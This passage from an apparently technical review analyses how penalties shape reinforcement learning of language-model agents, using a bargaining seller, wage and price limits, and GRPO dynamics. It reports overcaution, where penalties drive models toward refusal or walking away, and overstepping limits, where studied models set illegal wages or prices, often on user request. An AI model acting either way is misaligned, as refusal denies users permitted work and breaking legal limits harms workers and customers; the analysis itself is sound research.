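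*SB-TRPO* (2025), which targets hard constraints, reports a more encouraging pattern. Cost sometimes rose for a while as reward improved, but the method usually corrected it quickly. On one button-pressing task, both reward and cost kept improving when training lasted 125% longer. Under two rival methods, a robot car became overcautious and avoided the only part of the room where it could make progress on its task.

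To avoid that outcome, *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a loose cost limit and tightens it steadily, giving the agent a chance to learn the task before the limit becomes strict. An agent that settles in a safe area too early may never learn the task. As an invented example, suppose the limit starts at 50 and falls to 25 over 100 rounds. The agent could incur a cost of up to 50 at the start, 37.5 after 50 rounds and 25 from round 100 onwards. This is reasonable in a simulator, but it allows early violations that a hard floor would forbid.

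### Wage floors and price ceilings

Language models also get tasks in which pursuing the objective moves them closer to the limit. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight existing models economic roles and working tools, such as a command that sets an employee's wage, and recorded what each model did in 828 cases.

Violations were most frequent in the labour-market and online-platform scenarios, where seven of the models averaged 35.3% and 46.2% respectively, compared with between 8% and 11% in the other three scenarios. Ling and colleagues point out that cutting labour costs pushes wages towards the legal minimum, and raising revenue pushes prices towards the legal maximum.

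These averages are a poor measure of that effect, though. They include other offences, such as hidden fees and lower pay for women, and they include cases in which a user asks the model to break the rule. The rates for the two limits themselves look quite different:

| Model | Wage floor, no request | Wage floor, user asks for a violation | Price ceiling, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 44% | 11% |
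| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 96% | 34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 80% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 3% | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 82% | 81% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2% | 98% | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 100% | 98% |

Seven of the eight models nearly always respected the wage floor when nobody asked them to violate it, even though their objective was to cut costs. In one case, a company's draft plan set pay for new staff at 2,180 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the most violations overall, raised the wage to exactly 2,320. The price ceiling fits Ling and colleagues' explanation much better than the wage floor does.

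One test capped how much of a fund could go into one risky investment. When given only a target for returns, two of the eight models broke the cap in more than 90% of cases, but none of the eight broke it when a user asked them to.

These rates exclude cases in which the model took no action, whereas the caddy seller's walk-aways count as episodes without a violation. GLM-5 took no action in half of the price-ceiling cases without a request. Counting those cases as compliant lowers its violation rate from 21% to 10%.

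Ling and colleagues also ran the wage task for 30 consecutive periods and tightened the cost target every ten. All eight models complied for the first 20 periods. No legal wage could meet the final target of 2,200 yuan, and five models then paid illegal wages in 47% to 100% of their decisions. In matching runs with a fixed target, none did. This is good evidence that tightening the target caused the violations, at least for wages. In the price-ceiling scenario, it made no difference for seven of the models.

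These results give only a starting point for training, because the models' parameters didn't change during the tests. They can't show how fast a penalty would remove violations, or whether profits would improve before or after. A penalty would apply often at the price ceiling, but GPT-5.4 would almost never trigger one at the wage floor unless somebody asked it to underpay. A designer who trained it only on cases without such requests could record zero violations without reducing the 44%.

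### Conditions that separate the two groups

Four differences between these tasks could explain why violations disappear early in some of them. No study here varied the four one at a time, and the robot tasks also tended to use adaptive penalties, so the evidence for each is indirect.

In group-relative training, a penalty gives the most training signal when violations are common at the start but not universal, because the model learns the limit only from groups that contain both violations and compliant attempts. In groups of eight, if each attempt has a 25% chance of a violation, as the caddy seller's did at first, about 90% of groups contain both. At the 12.7% rate of format errors in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 66% do. Only 15% do when the violation rate is 2% or 98%, and 98% is the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B broke the price ceiling.

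An agent can learn to comply early if it has a fallback action that complies immediately and takes little skill, but having one doesn't guarantee that it will. The seller can walk away, and a mathematics model can put a guess in the right format. A robot surrounded by moving objects may have no action that is always safe, so it has to learn some of the task before it can comply. In Remedy Rush, the agent can comply by standing still, but the agent with the adaptive penalty learned to collect rewards first.

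Bargaining is an unusually favourable case because pursuing the objective mostly moved the agents away from the limit. A higher price takes a seller further above its cost, and a lower offer takes a buyer further below its budget. The exception was the pressure to close deals, which pushes a seller towards accepting a loss. A robot whose goal lies beyond the hazards, or an agent that has to cut wages, moves towards a violation as it makes progress.

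Compliance can depend on one decision or on a long sequence of them. The caddy seller sends at most seven messages, so it can get through 95% of negotiations without a violation if each message has a 0.7% chance of one and the chances are independent. The simulated car acts for 500 time steps per episode, and under the same assumption it would need a chance of about 0.01% per step to keep 95% of episodes free of violations. But the car's steps aren't independent. A car that is going too fast may already be unable to avoid the next obstacle, so the action that needs correcting can come well before the violation that triggers the penalty.

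## What does the learning rule itself say about removing and acquiring a behaviour?

The basic learning rule is no faster at removing behaviour than at building it. With equal rewards at stake, it takes exactly as long to push a behaviour down from 25% to 0.5% as to bring one up from 0.5% to 25%. The speed depends on how often the agent already does the behaviour and how much reward is at stake. The caddy seller stopped pricing below cost long before it learned to bargain because both factors made the price floor quicker to learn.

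### A policy with two actions

Suppose the seller makes one choice per episode, naming a price below cost with probability p and doing something else with probability 1 − p. The below-cost price earns Δ less than the alternative. In the seller's first update steps, Δ was about 1, because a below-cost price earned −1 and nearly everything else earned close to 0.

The policy stores an internal score θ for the illegal price and converts it into a probability with the function p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which makes θ the log-odds of p. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for any action's score as the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Applied to the illegal price, the formula works out like this:

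1. The average reward lies pΔ below the reward for the alternative.
2. The illegal price earns Δ less than the alternative, so it earns Δ(1 − p) less than the average.
3. The gradient for θ is therefore −Δp(1 − p).
4. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so dp/dt = −Δp²(1 − p)².

Here t is training time, scaled by the learning rate. If training also updates a separate score for the alternative, everything happens twice as fast, but the comparisons below stay the same. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same gradient for competition between whole policies rather than single actions.

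The probability p enters the equation twice because the agent learns about an illegal price only in episodes where it names one, and because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability is already small. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a rare action gets a larger update when the agent tries it, but the increase is too small to compensate for much here. A sampled violation moves the score by 0.995Δ when violations occur in 0.5% of episodes and by 0.75Δ when they occur in 25%, but the agent samples violations fifty times less often at the lower rate.

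The time the probability p takes to move from one value to another is the difference between F at those two values, divided by Δ, where F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | 0.5% | 5% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −209.6 | −24.8 | −4.9 | 4.9 |

Reducing a behaviour from 25% to 5% takes about 20/Δ, and reducing it from 5% to 0.5% takes about 185/Δ more. The last 4.5 percentage points therefore take about nine tenths of the total time. Raising a behaviour from 0.5% to 75% with the same gap Δ takes about 214/Δ, of which 205/Δ is spent reaching 25%.

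The rule is symmetric, so the comparison depends on how often each behaviour occurs at the start. If a useful behaviour already occurs in 25% of episodes, bringing it to 75% takes about 10/Δ, a twentieth of the time needed to get rid of the violations. In that run, the objective would improve long before the violations disappeared.

The size of the gap, Δ, matters just as much, because each of these times is divided by it. Early in training, the seller's deals captured about 0.05 of the surplus, and walking away earned 0. The reward for closing such a deal is a twentieth of the reward for avoiding a violation, so at the same frequency the seller would take twenty times as long to learn to close deals as to learn to avoid violations.

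### The last violations

When p is small, the equation is close to dp/dt = −Δp², so 1/p grows by about Δ per unit of time. Each halving of the violation rate takes twice as long as the one before. Going from 0.5% to 0.05% takes about 1,800/Δ units of time, nearly nine times as long as going from 25% to 0.5%.

The learning rule slows down because the remaining violations reduce reward only slightly. For the same reason, the slowdown hardly matters for an agent with a soft preference, but it does matter for a hard floor, which requires eliminating the last half per cent as well.

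Mei and colleagues proved that the slow tail also occurs with more than two actions. With exact gradients, the gap between this type of policy's average reward and the best achievable shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and this update can't improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. Their result covers policies with a separate score for each action in each situation. A language model shares its parameters across situations, so learning to refuse one illegal price may help it refuse others, or interfere with something else.

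The proof also shows that an agent can be far from its objective and still receive almost no push towards it if it rarely takes the best action. In one of the paper's examples, three actions earn 5, 4 and 4. If the policy takes the best one with probability 0.2%, it earns on average 0.998 less than it could, yet the length of the gradient is at most 0.003.

### Updates that move the log-odds at a constant rate

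Some algorithms don't have this tail. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the plain gradient with the natural policy gradient, which accounts for how much a change in the scores alters the policy's probabilities. When the rewards are known exactly, the natural policy gradient update adds the learning rate times each action's reward to that action's score. The difference between two actions' scores then changes by Δ per unit of time, however rare either action has become.

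Under this rule, the time any change takes is the distance in log-odds divided by Δ. Falling from 25% to 0.5% takes 4.2/Δ, and rising from 0.5% to 75% takes 6.4/Δ. Acquiring a behaviour is still somewhat slower than removing one, but only because 75% is further from 0.5% than 25% is.

This version deserves attention because, according to the 2021 paper, the natural gradient is the prototype for many practical methods, including the widely used PPO. So which rule fits the seller better? Both can pass through its violation rates of 25% at step 0 and 0.5% at step 12, since the learning rate is free to take any value. They disagree about the steps in between and afterwards:

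| Update step | Violation rate, plain gradient | Violation rate, constant log-odds rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 0.25% | 0.008% |
| 72 | 0.08% | practically 0 |

The plain gradient would have cut violations to under 6% after a single step. Liu and colleagues describe all of the first 12 steps as a phase of eliminating violations, which sounds more like the gradual decline in the last column. After step 12, however, the rate stayed near 0.5%, which implies two or three violations in the 512 episodes of step 24. A constant log-odds rate would have produced 0.04 on average. The plain gradient predicts a little over one, which is closer, but it also predicts a continuing decline.

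The late rise in surplus share gives another rough check. Suppose a good bargaining strategy earns 0.65 more than the untrained seller's usual deal, and the seller uses it in 75% of episodes by about step 60. At the speeds in the table, the plain gradient would produce that delay if the untrained seller already used the strategy in about one episode in 650. At a constant log-odds rate, the starting frequency would have to be about one in 280,000. The seller played only about 31,000 episodes in those 60 steps, so at that frequency it would probably never have tried the strategy.

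So the early fall in the seller's violations looks more like a constant rate, while the long tail and the skill it acquires late look more like the plain gradient. Neither two-action model can be right in detail, because a seller has many ways to name an illegal price. Some products may also be much harder for it than others, and a few of these could keep the overall violation rate near 0.5% under either rule.

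The faster rule can also settle on the wrong action. When the algorithm has to estimate rewards from sampled actions, the natural-gradient update in the 2021 paper divides the sampled action's reward by its probability. A mediocre action that the agent tries early can therefore get a large boost. The agent then samples it more often and may never sample the best action again. Mei and colleagues prove a general trade-off for algorithms that learn only from their own samples. Such an algorithm can either be certain to find the best action, converging no faster than 1/t, or converge faster and risk settling on the wrong one. They proved this for a single repeated decision with noise-free rewards, and bargaining gives the agent many more opportunities to settle too early.

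### What a group of eight attempts can teach

The equations so far describe average behaviour, but a real update uses a limited number of episodes. At each step, the seller played eight episodes for each of 64 products. If each episode has an independent chance p of containing a violation, a product's group of eight contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Violation rate | Groups with at least one violation | Expected number out of 64 |
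|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 58 |
| 5% | 34% | 22 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 2.5 |

At the start, the seller can learn about the floor from nearly every product, but by step 12 it can do so from only two or three. It can still learn about prices from the other groups, as long as its attempts within a group earn different rewards.

Suppose k of the eight attempts contain a violation, the rest earn 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average without scaling. In the two-action model, that group lowers the log-odds of a violation by Δ × (k/8) × (1 − k/8), up to a factor of the learning rate. One violation gives a decrease of 0.11Δ, four give 0.25Δ, and none or eight give zero. Averaged over all groups, the decrease is seven eighths of the plain gradient, Δp(1 − p). The growing scarcity of informative groups is therefore another description of the slow tail and shouldn't be counted as a second cause.

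In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the reward curve in which the group size, meaning the number of attempts per group, affects the random fluctuation but, to a first approximation, not the average path. The formula explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models and two group sizes. It also allows for a slow start, which they attribute to momentum, the part of the last update that many optimisers carry into the next.

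Applying their formula to the seller would be risky. It assumes that the average reward alone summarises the state of the policy, and the seller's early rise in reward came almost entirely from fewer violations.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, studied what happens when failures become rare. They selected 2,147 problems that a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary training on these problems raised the model's average score on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%. For each problem, they then started the model partway through one of its own wrong answers, at a point from which it succeeded about half the time. Training from these starting points raised the score to 44.5%.

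The model could still learn from these problems, but ordinary sampling rarely produced a mistake for it to learn from. A similar method might work for a price floor. A designer could save the conversations that led to the last few violations and start new episodes just before the illegal offer. But Kim and colleagues measured general mathematical accuracy rather than the failure rate on the selected problems, so we can't infer from their result how much such training would lower a violation rate.

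### How one violation can hide a good deal

Violations can also weaken the signal for the objective, depending on whether the algorithm divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO formula does, or only subtracts the mean.

The table uses an invented group of eight attempts. One contains a violation, five end without a deal, and two end in deals with surplus shares of 0.05 and 0.10. In the last column, a sixth attempt that ends without a deal replaces the violation.

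| Attempt | Reward | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the deviation | Divided, with the violation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | −1 | −0.89 | −2.63 | – |
| No deal | 0 | +0.11 | +0.31 | −0.54 |
| Small deal | 0.05 | +0.16 | +0.46 | +0.90 |
| Better deal | 0.10 | +0.21 | +0.61 | +2.33 |
| Lead of the better deal over no deal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.87 |

The standard deviation is 0.34 with the violation in the group, nearly all of it due to the −1, and 0.035 without it. The better deal earns 0.10 more than no deal in both cases, but its lead in advantage is ten times as large without the violation. The advantage of walking away also changes sign, so the algorithm reinforces walking away when the group contains a violation and discourages it otherwise.

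*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem for rewards with several components, where a shared denominator lets the component with the largest scale dominate. One remedy is to scale the components separately before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes. In the invented group, this would restore the better deal's lead over no deal to about 2.9, even with the violation present. That figure is before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

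The seller study probably didn't divide by the deviation, although dividing would explain the seller's timing, because violations would obscure the differences between deals until training removed them, and the seller would then start responding to prices. Liu and colleagues ran the training on Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, whose *Tutorial 402* gives the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean. According to the tutorial, the company intentionally leaves out the division because it gives disproportionately large updates to very easy and very hard questions, whose rewards vary little.

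If Liu and colleagues kept that default, the third column of the table applies, and the better deal leads by 0.10 with or without a violation. Eliminating violations would then not have amplified the objective's signal. It would have been weak early on because the early deals were all nearly worthless, and it could grow only when the seller began to find better ones. The same doubt applies to the buyer experiment, which used GRPO but also ran on Tinker.

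When an algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the size of the penalty can stop mattering. In a group with one violation and seven attempts that earn 0, a penalty of −0.1 produces the same advantages as a penalty of −10, because the standard deviation is proportional to the penalty. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a version of this for language-model agents that fail every attempt in a group. If a small bonus accounts for most of the remaining variation in reward, the division cancels the weight the designer gave it, and the bonus produces full-sized advantages.

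Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the slow tail in small groups either. Kim and colleagues show that with right-or-wrong rewards, signal strength is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks more slowly than p(1 − p) as failures become rare. But that formula gives the average for large groups. In a group of eight, a single violation gives a push of 0.33 whatever the overall violation rate p, but the share of groups containing one still falls almost in proportion to p.

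The amplification in the last column of the table also has a drawback. Once the violation is gone, a lead of ten cents counts as much as a lead of one cent or one dollar would. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small deviation also magnifies random error in the gradient. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact.

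The seller's profit can be calculated exactly, but it depends partly on luck because the same offer may succeed with one simulated buyer and fail with another. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, argues that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards works as an adaptive step size, and *GDPO* found no improvement in convergence or final performance from leaving the division out. The masking effect follows from the arithmetic, but whether removing it speeds up learning depends on the task.

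### Why acquisition is usually harder in practice

If the learning rule works the same way for removing and acquiring a behaviour, the difference must come from the tasks. A violation is a single act, but a valuable skill usually combines several, so the probability of performing the skill is the product of the probabilities of those acts.

The caddy seller's strategy of testing several buyers and selling to the richest is a skill of this kind. Suppose it requires five independent choices and the untrained seller gets each right 30% of the time. It would then get all five right in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of episodes, which is roughly one episode per update step.

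The probability of respecting the floor throughout an episode is also a product of probabilities, one for each message, but these start out far higher. If a seller sends seven messages and avoids a violation in 75% of episodes, about 96% of its messages already contain a legal price.

The product also produces a long plateau. Let q be the probability of each correct choice, and suppose that the seller earns a reward S if it gets all five right and 0 otherwise. The plain gradient for the log-odds of each choice is Sq⁵(1 − q). At q = 30% this is 0.0017S, compared with 0.21S for a skill that needs only one choice. As all five choices improve together, the push grows:

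| Probability of each choice | Probability of all five | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 0 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 143/S |
| 50% | 3.1% | 185/S |
| 70% | 17% | 215/S |
| 90% | 59% | 236/S |

The success rate rises slowly from 0.24% to 3% for almost four fifths of the time, then quickly to 59%. Nothing new happens in the algorithm when the fast rise begins. The late rise in the seller's surplus share has a broadly similar shape.

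The comparison exaggerates the difficulty because the real reward isn't all or nothing. A seller that holds out for a slightly better price earns slightly more, even if it never finds the richest buyer, and these small gains can guide it towards the full strategy. They may also lead it to a less useful strategy, such as closing quickly with whoever bids first.

#### Finding the skill at all

The agent learns nothing about the full strategy until it happens to carry it out, whereas the table assumes that a strategy with a probability of 0.24% provides 0.24% of the full learning signal at every step. With 512 episodes per step, a strategy that occurs in 0.24% of episodes is absent from about 29% of steps, and one that occurs in 0.01% is absent from 95%.

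A penalty for violations rarely faces this problem, because an agent with many violations has already found the behaviour it must drop, and often has a fallback action too. (What it does with the freed probability is a separate matter.)

Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates how much these initial frequencies can affect acquisition. Three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy begins by taking the worst one 94% of the time. In one run the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, and the policy converges quickly. In the other run those two figures are swapped, and learning goes quite differently. The gradient formula then favours the second-best action at first, because the policy takes it five times as often as the best action and it earns only slightly less. The first push on the second-best action's score is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149), or 0.038, while the push on the best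 action's score is 0.01 × (1.0 − 0.149), or 0.0085.

#### Deciding which message deserves the credit

If a seller gets $32.50 for the caddy, the reason might be its first message, its third message or a generous buyer. All three of the seller's messages get the same advantage, so only comparing many episodes can separate these causes.

The floor is comparatively easy to learn because an illegal price always leads to the penalty, however the buyer would have responded. Opening with a demand for the full list price is harder to learn because the demand comes several messages before the deal and may appear in both good and bad episodes.

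Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that group-relative training assigns some credit within an episode under certain conditions. When several attempts begin with identical text, the shared part in effect receives the average reward of those attempts. They found that such overlaps were common in real mathematics training. One drawback they found is that the algorithm can make the beginning of a successful attempt less likely if other attempts that began the same way turned out badly.

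Violations can delay the learning of a bargaining skill in this way even when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose three of eight attempts open by demanding list price. One of them ends in an excellent deal worth 0.85, and the other two later offer a price below cost and earn −1 each. The remaining five attempts end without a deal and earn 0. The average reward is −0.38 for the three attempts with this opening and −0.14 for the whole group, so the update makes the opening less likely even though it led to the only good deal.

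If the two sellers that broke their floor had walked away instead, the three attempts would average 0.28 and the group 0.11, and training would make the same opening more likely. An agent that has stopped breaking its floor can therefore learn more from its early moves, because a mistake at the end no longer lowers their score. It is hard to say how much this affected the caddy seller, because each of its messages begins with private reasoning. Two attempts therefore rarely share much identical text, and any effect would have to carry over between openings that are only similar.

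The same reasoning helps explain why the budget-limited buyer made early progress on its objective. It first learned to open with a lower offer, which only requires changing one number in one message. The buyer presumably varied that number from attempt to attempt, so it could discover that a lower opening can lead to a cheaper purchase without needing a rare sequence of moves. It learned later to persuade a reluctant seller to accept such an offer, which takes several messages.

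## What does the agent do instead once a behaviour is penalised?

The agent mostly does more of what it was already likely to do, because a penalty doesn't indicate which legal action is best. Penalties alone can produce a large improvement when good actions are already common, but the agent can end up walking away if that was already its most common legal action.

### Where the freed probability goes

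Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive how a penalty changes a language model's internal score for each possible next token. Suppose the model gives a token probability p, uses it in a wrong answer and earns −1. The changes are then proportional to:

- −p(1 − p) for that token
- +p × (the token's own probability) for every other token

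If a seller received a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 for everything else, its average update would have exactly this form, with actions in place of tokens.

The formula seems to imply that the legal actions share the freed probability in proportion to their size, as they would under a mask. But the proportional increase is in the scores, and adding to a score multiplies a probability. The likeliest legal action gets the largest addition, so it pulls ahead of the others. Some of them even lose probability:

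1. An action gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average score, weighted by the actions' probabilities.
2. That average rises by p × (S − p(1 − p)), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of the legal actions.
3. A legal action therefore gains only if its own probability is above S − p(1 − p).

The table applies this to a seller with four options and invented starting probabilities. The third column shows the probabilities the formula gives when violations reach 0.5%, and the last column shows what they would be if the legal options kept their original ratios.

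| Option | Start | After the penalty | With ratios kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price below cost | 25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Walk away | 60% | 95.7% | 79.6% |
| Accept a bid just above cost | 14% | 3.6% | 18.6% |
| Demand list price from several buyers | 1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

At the start, S is 0.38 and p(1 − p) is 0.19, so an option becomes more likely only if its probability is above 0.19, and walking away is the only one that qualifies. The best strategy becomes five times rarer, although it is never penalised. Rewarding it with 0.85 would not prevent the initial fall, because the seller uses it too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

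This outcome depends on the learning rule. The natural policy gradient would lower only the violation's score and leave the ratios between legal options unchanged, as in the last column. The real caddy seller also did better than the results in the third column, since it still closed deals in 46% of episodes when its violations had almost vanished.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the seller named an illegal price 60% of the time and walked away 25% of the time, the bar in step 3 would be below zero and every legal option would become more likely. A penalty spreads probability out when the penalised action is dominant, but can concentrate it when that action is less likely.

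Researchers disagree about whether penalties preserve variety, and the answer may depend on how likely the penalised tokens were. Zhu and colleagues interpret their formula as a way to preserve plausible alternatives. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same formula and predicts a "rich-get-richer" collapse onto the dominant option. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both effects. The model's output became more varied when they strengthened the penalty on likely tokens in wrong answers, and less varied when they strengthened it on unlikely ones.

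When penalties concentrate the policy, probability moves from unlikely outputs to the one the model already favoured, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers. With a hard floor, each penalty therefore concentrates the policy most once violations have become rare, although each update step then contains few of them.

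### Learning mathematics from mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how well a model can learn from penalties alone. They used 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and sampled eight answers to each. One version of the training only lowered the probability of wrong answers, and another only raised the probability of right ones.

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that can either answer directly or reason at length first in a "thinking" mode, was trained with thinking mode off. Training only on wrong answers raised its score on the MATH test to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking mode on. GRPO, which uses both right and wrong answers, reached 93.9%. Training only on right answers brought no improvement.

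The model already had the ability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewarding right answers entrenched its usual way of responding, while penalising wrong ones gave its better methods a chance to emerge. That is plausible, but GRPO scored equally well, which shows that rewarding right answers does no harm when wrong ones are also penalised.

Training on right answers alone did help the other model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column below gives the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

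| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

The untrained model could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts. Training on wrong answers made it succeed more often but did not expand the set of problems it could solve. Zhu and colleagues describe this as refining existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training only on wrong answers, but not when they added right answers at a tenth of the weight.

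Both of their models were already strong at mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks each model was good at and tasks it was not. Wrong-only training worked mainly where the model was already capable. On unfamiliar tasks it produced no substantial learning, though ordinary training could succeed there. On one set of logic puzzles, ordinary rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%.

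Tang and colleagues found that the result also varies between models on mathematics. Training only on wrong answers helped Qwen2.5-7B-Math, though less than training on right and wrong answers together, and it damaged a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without improving steadily, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. They explain that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, which made irrelevant tokens more common.

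*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similar breakdown on a graph-search task that the model never solved. Under one training method, large negative updates made the model repeat a single character. Starting with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

The caddy seller's situation is closer to the logic puzzles than to MATH. A mathematics model that answers 63% of questions correctly before training will usually switch to a right answer when a penalty discourages a wrong one. But an untrained seller that stops offering $18.00 is unlikely to start playing three buyers against each other, so it needs some reward that distinguishes good legal deals from bad ones.

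### Compliance through a fallback action

An agent that stops offering $18.00 is much more likely to switch to a fallback action such as walking away. A chat model's equivalent is refusing to answer.

A fallback action usually satisfies many floors at once. Suppose a chat model has to follow ten rules, and an ordinary answer has an independent 95% chance of satisfying each. The answer satisfies all ten only about 60% of the time, while a refusal always satisfies all ten. The ten penalties, each reasonable by itself, therefore all favour refusal.

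Heavier penalties can also slow the learning of the objective. Tang and colleagues found that putting too much weight on wrong answers made the model "overly cautious" and slowed its progress. The best setting still gave wrong answers twice the weight of right ones, so a strong penalty was not harmful in itself. The cautious model made long, exploratory attempts at mathematics rather than refusing to answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about fallback actions.

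Walking away is sometimes correct, as it was for the buyer in Liu and colleagues' study when the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget. A good reward should therefore favour walking away from bad deals without making it a safe choice in every negotiation.

#### Making the fallback expensive

One approach is to penalise walking away. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to sell contracts with up to ten terms, such as price and delivery. A deal earned a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how good it was for the seller, and no deal earned −0.3, so even the worst contract scored higher than no deal.

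Applying the same charge to the caddy shows its advantages and its cost:

| Comparison | Walking away earns 0 | Walking away earns −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a $19.00 deal over walking away | 0.015 | 0.315 |
| Advantage of walking away over a violation | 1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of success that justifies holding out for list price instead of taking $19.00 | 1.5% | 24% |

The seller would have 21 times as much incentive to close a low-priced deal and would still prefer walking away to a violation. But holding out for the list price would become much riskier, so the charge could turn an agent that always walks away into one that accepts the first legal bid.

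After 104 update steps, Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers had improved on the untrained models, with gains ranging from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest on a scale from −0.3 to 1. Tabacof and Joglekar fixed the charge in advance and never varied it, so it is unclear how much it contributed to these gains. Their sellers also had no price floor, so it is unclear how the charge would interact with a penalty for violations.

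#### Comparing a deal with the best alternative

Negotiation theory offers a less crude standard, the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is the best outcome a negotiator can get if the talks fail. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *BATNA* recommends using it to set the point at which to reject an offer. If another customer will pay $22.00 for the caddy tomorrow, selling it for $19.00 today doesn't break the floor but brings in $3.00 less.

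*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, turns this idea into a reward. If a deal captures more than a fixed share of the maximum gain, the agent's reward is the share it captured. A deal below that threshold earns a penalty, and walking away earns 0. With a threshold of 0.2, a caddy deal would have to reach $22.00 to beat walking away.

The submission applies the threshold only to negotiations over several items. The authors argue that in price bargaining it would penalise legitimate deals with thin margins. For example, the caddy's poorest buyer can never pay more than $19.24.

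They trained Qwen3-30B with the threshold and, for comparison, with an ordinary surplus reward, under which any deal scores at least as well as no deal. The table shows results from 100 scenarios per test. The third figure in each cell is the average gain per negotiation, counting no deal as 0 and assuming the share is averaged over closed deals.

| Test | Surplus reward: deals, share, average gain | Threshold reward: deals, share, average gain |
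|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 90%, 0.55, 0.50 | 78%, 0.70, 0.55 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 78%, 0.58, 0.45 | 76%, 0.58, 0.44 |
| Job Interview (not used in training) | 91%, 0.63, 0.57 | 83%, 0.70, 0.58 |

The threshold made the agent more selective in two of the three tests, but this helped little when walking away was worth nothing. Being selective helps more when walking away has value. If walking away from Deal or No Deal were worth 0.3, the agent would average 0.53 with the surplus reward and 0.61 with the threshold.

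At first the agent often fell back on walking away, but it did so less as it learned to negotiate deals above the threshold. It avoided the deadlock that the budget-limited buyer went through.

On Amazon price bargaining, where the threshold didn't apply, the threshold agent captured 0.80 and the surplus agent 0.47. The paper comparing them suggests that a willingness to walk away carried over from the other tasks. But Liu and colleagues' buyer reached 0.84 with a surplus reward when it trained on Amazon products alone, so the surplus agent may simply have been a weak baseline, which makes the comparison harder to trust.

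The threshold also only stands in for a real best alternative, which changes from one negotiation to the next. However, it does provide a way to distinguish between walking away sensibly and accepting a bad deal, which Bergemann and colleagues found their own reward lacked.

### When good answers fall with the bad ones

A penalty can also lower the probability of behaviour that the designer wants to keep. The clearest evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO rewards widening the gap between their probabilities, so it can succeed while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

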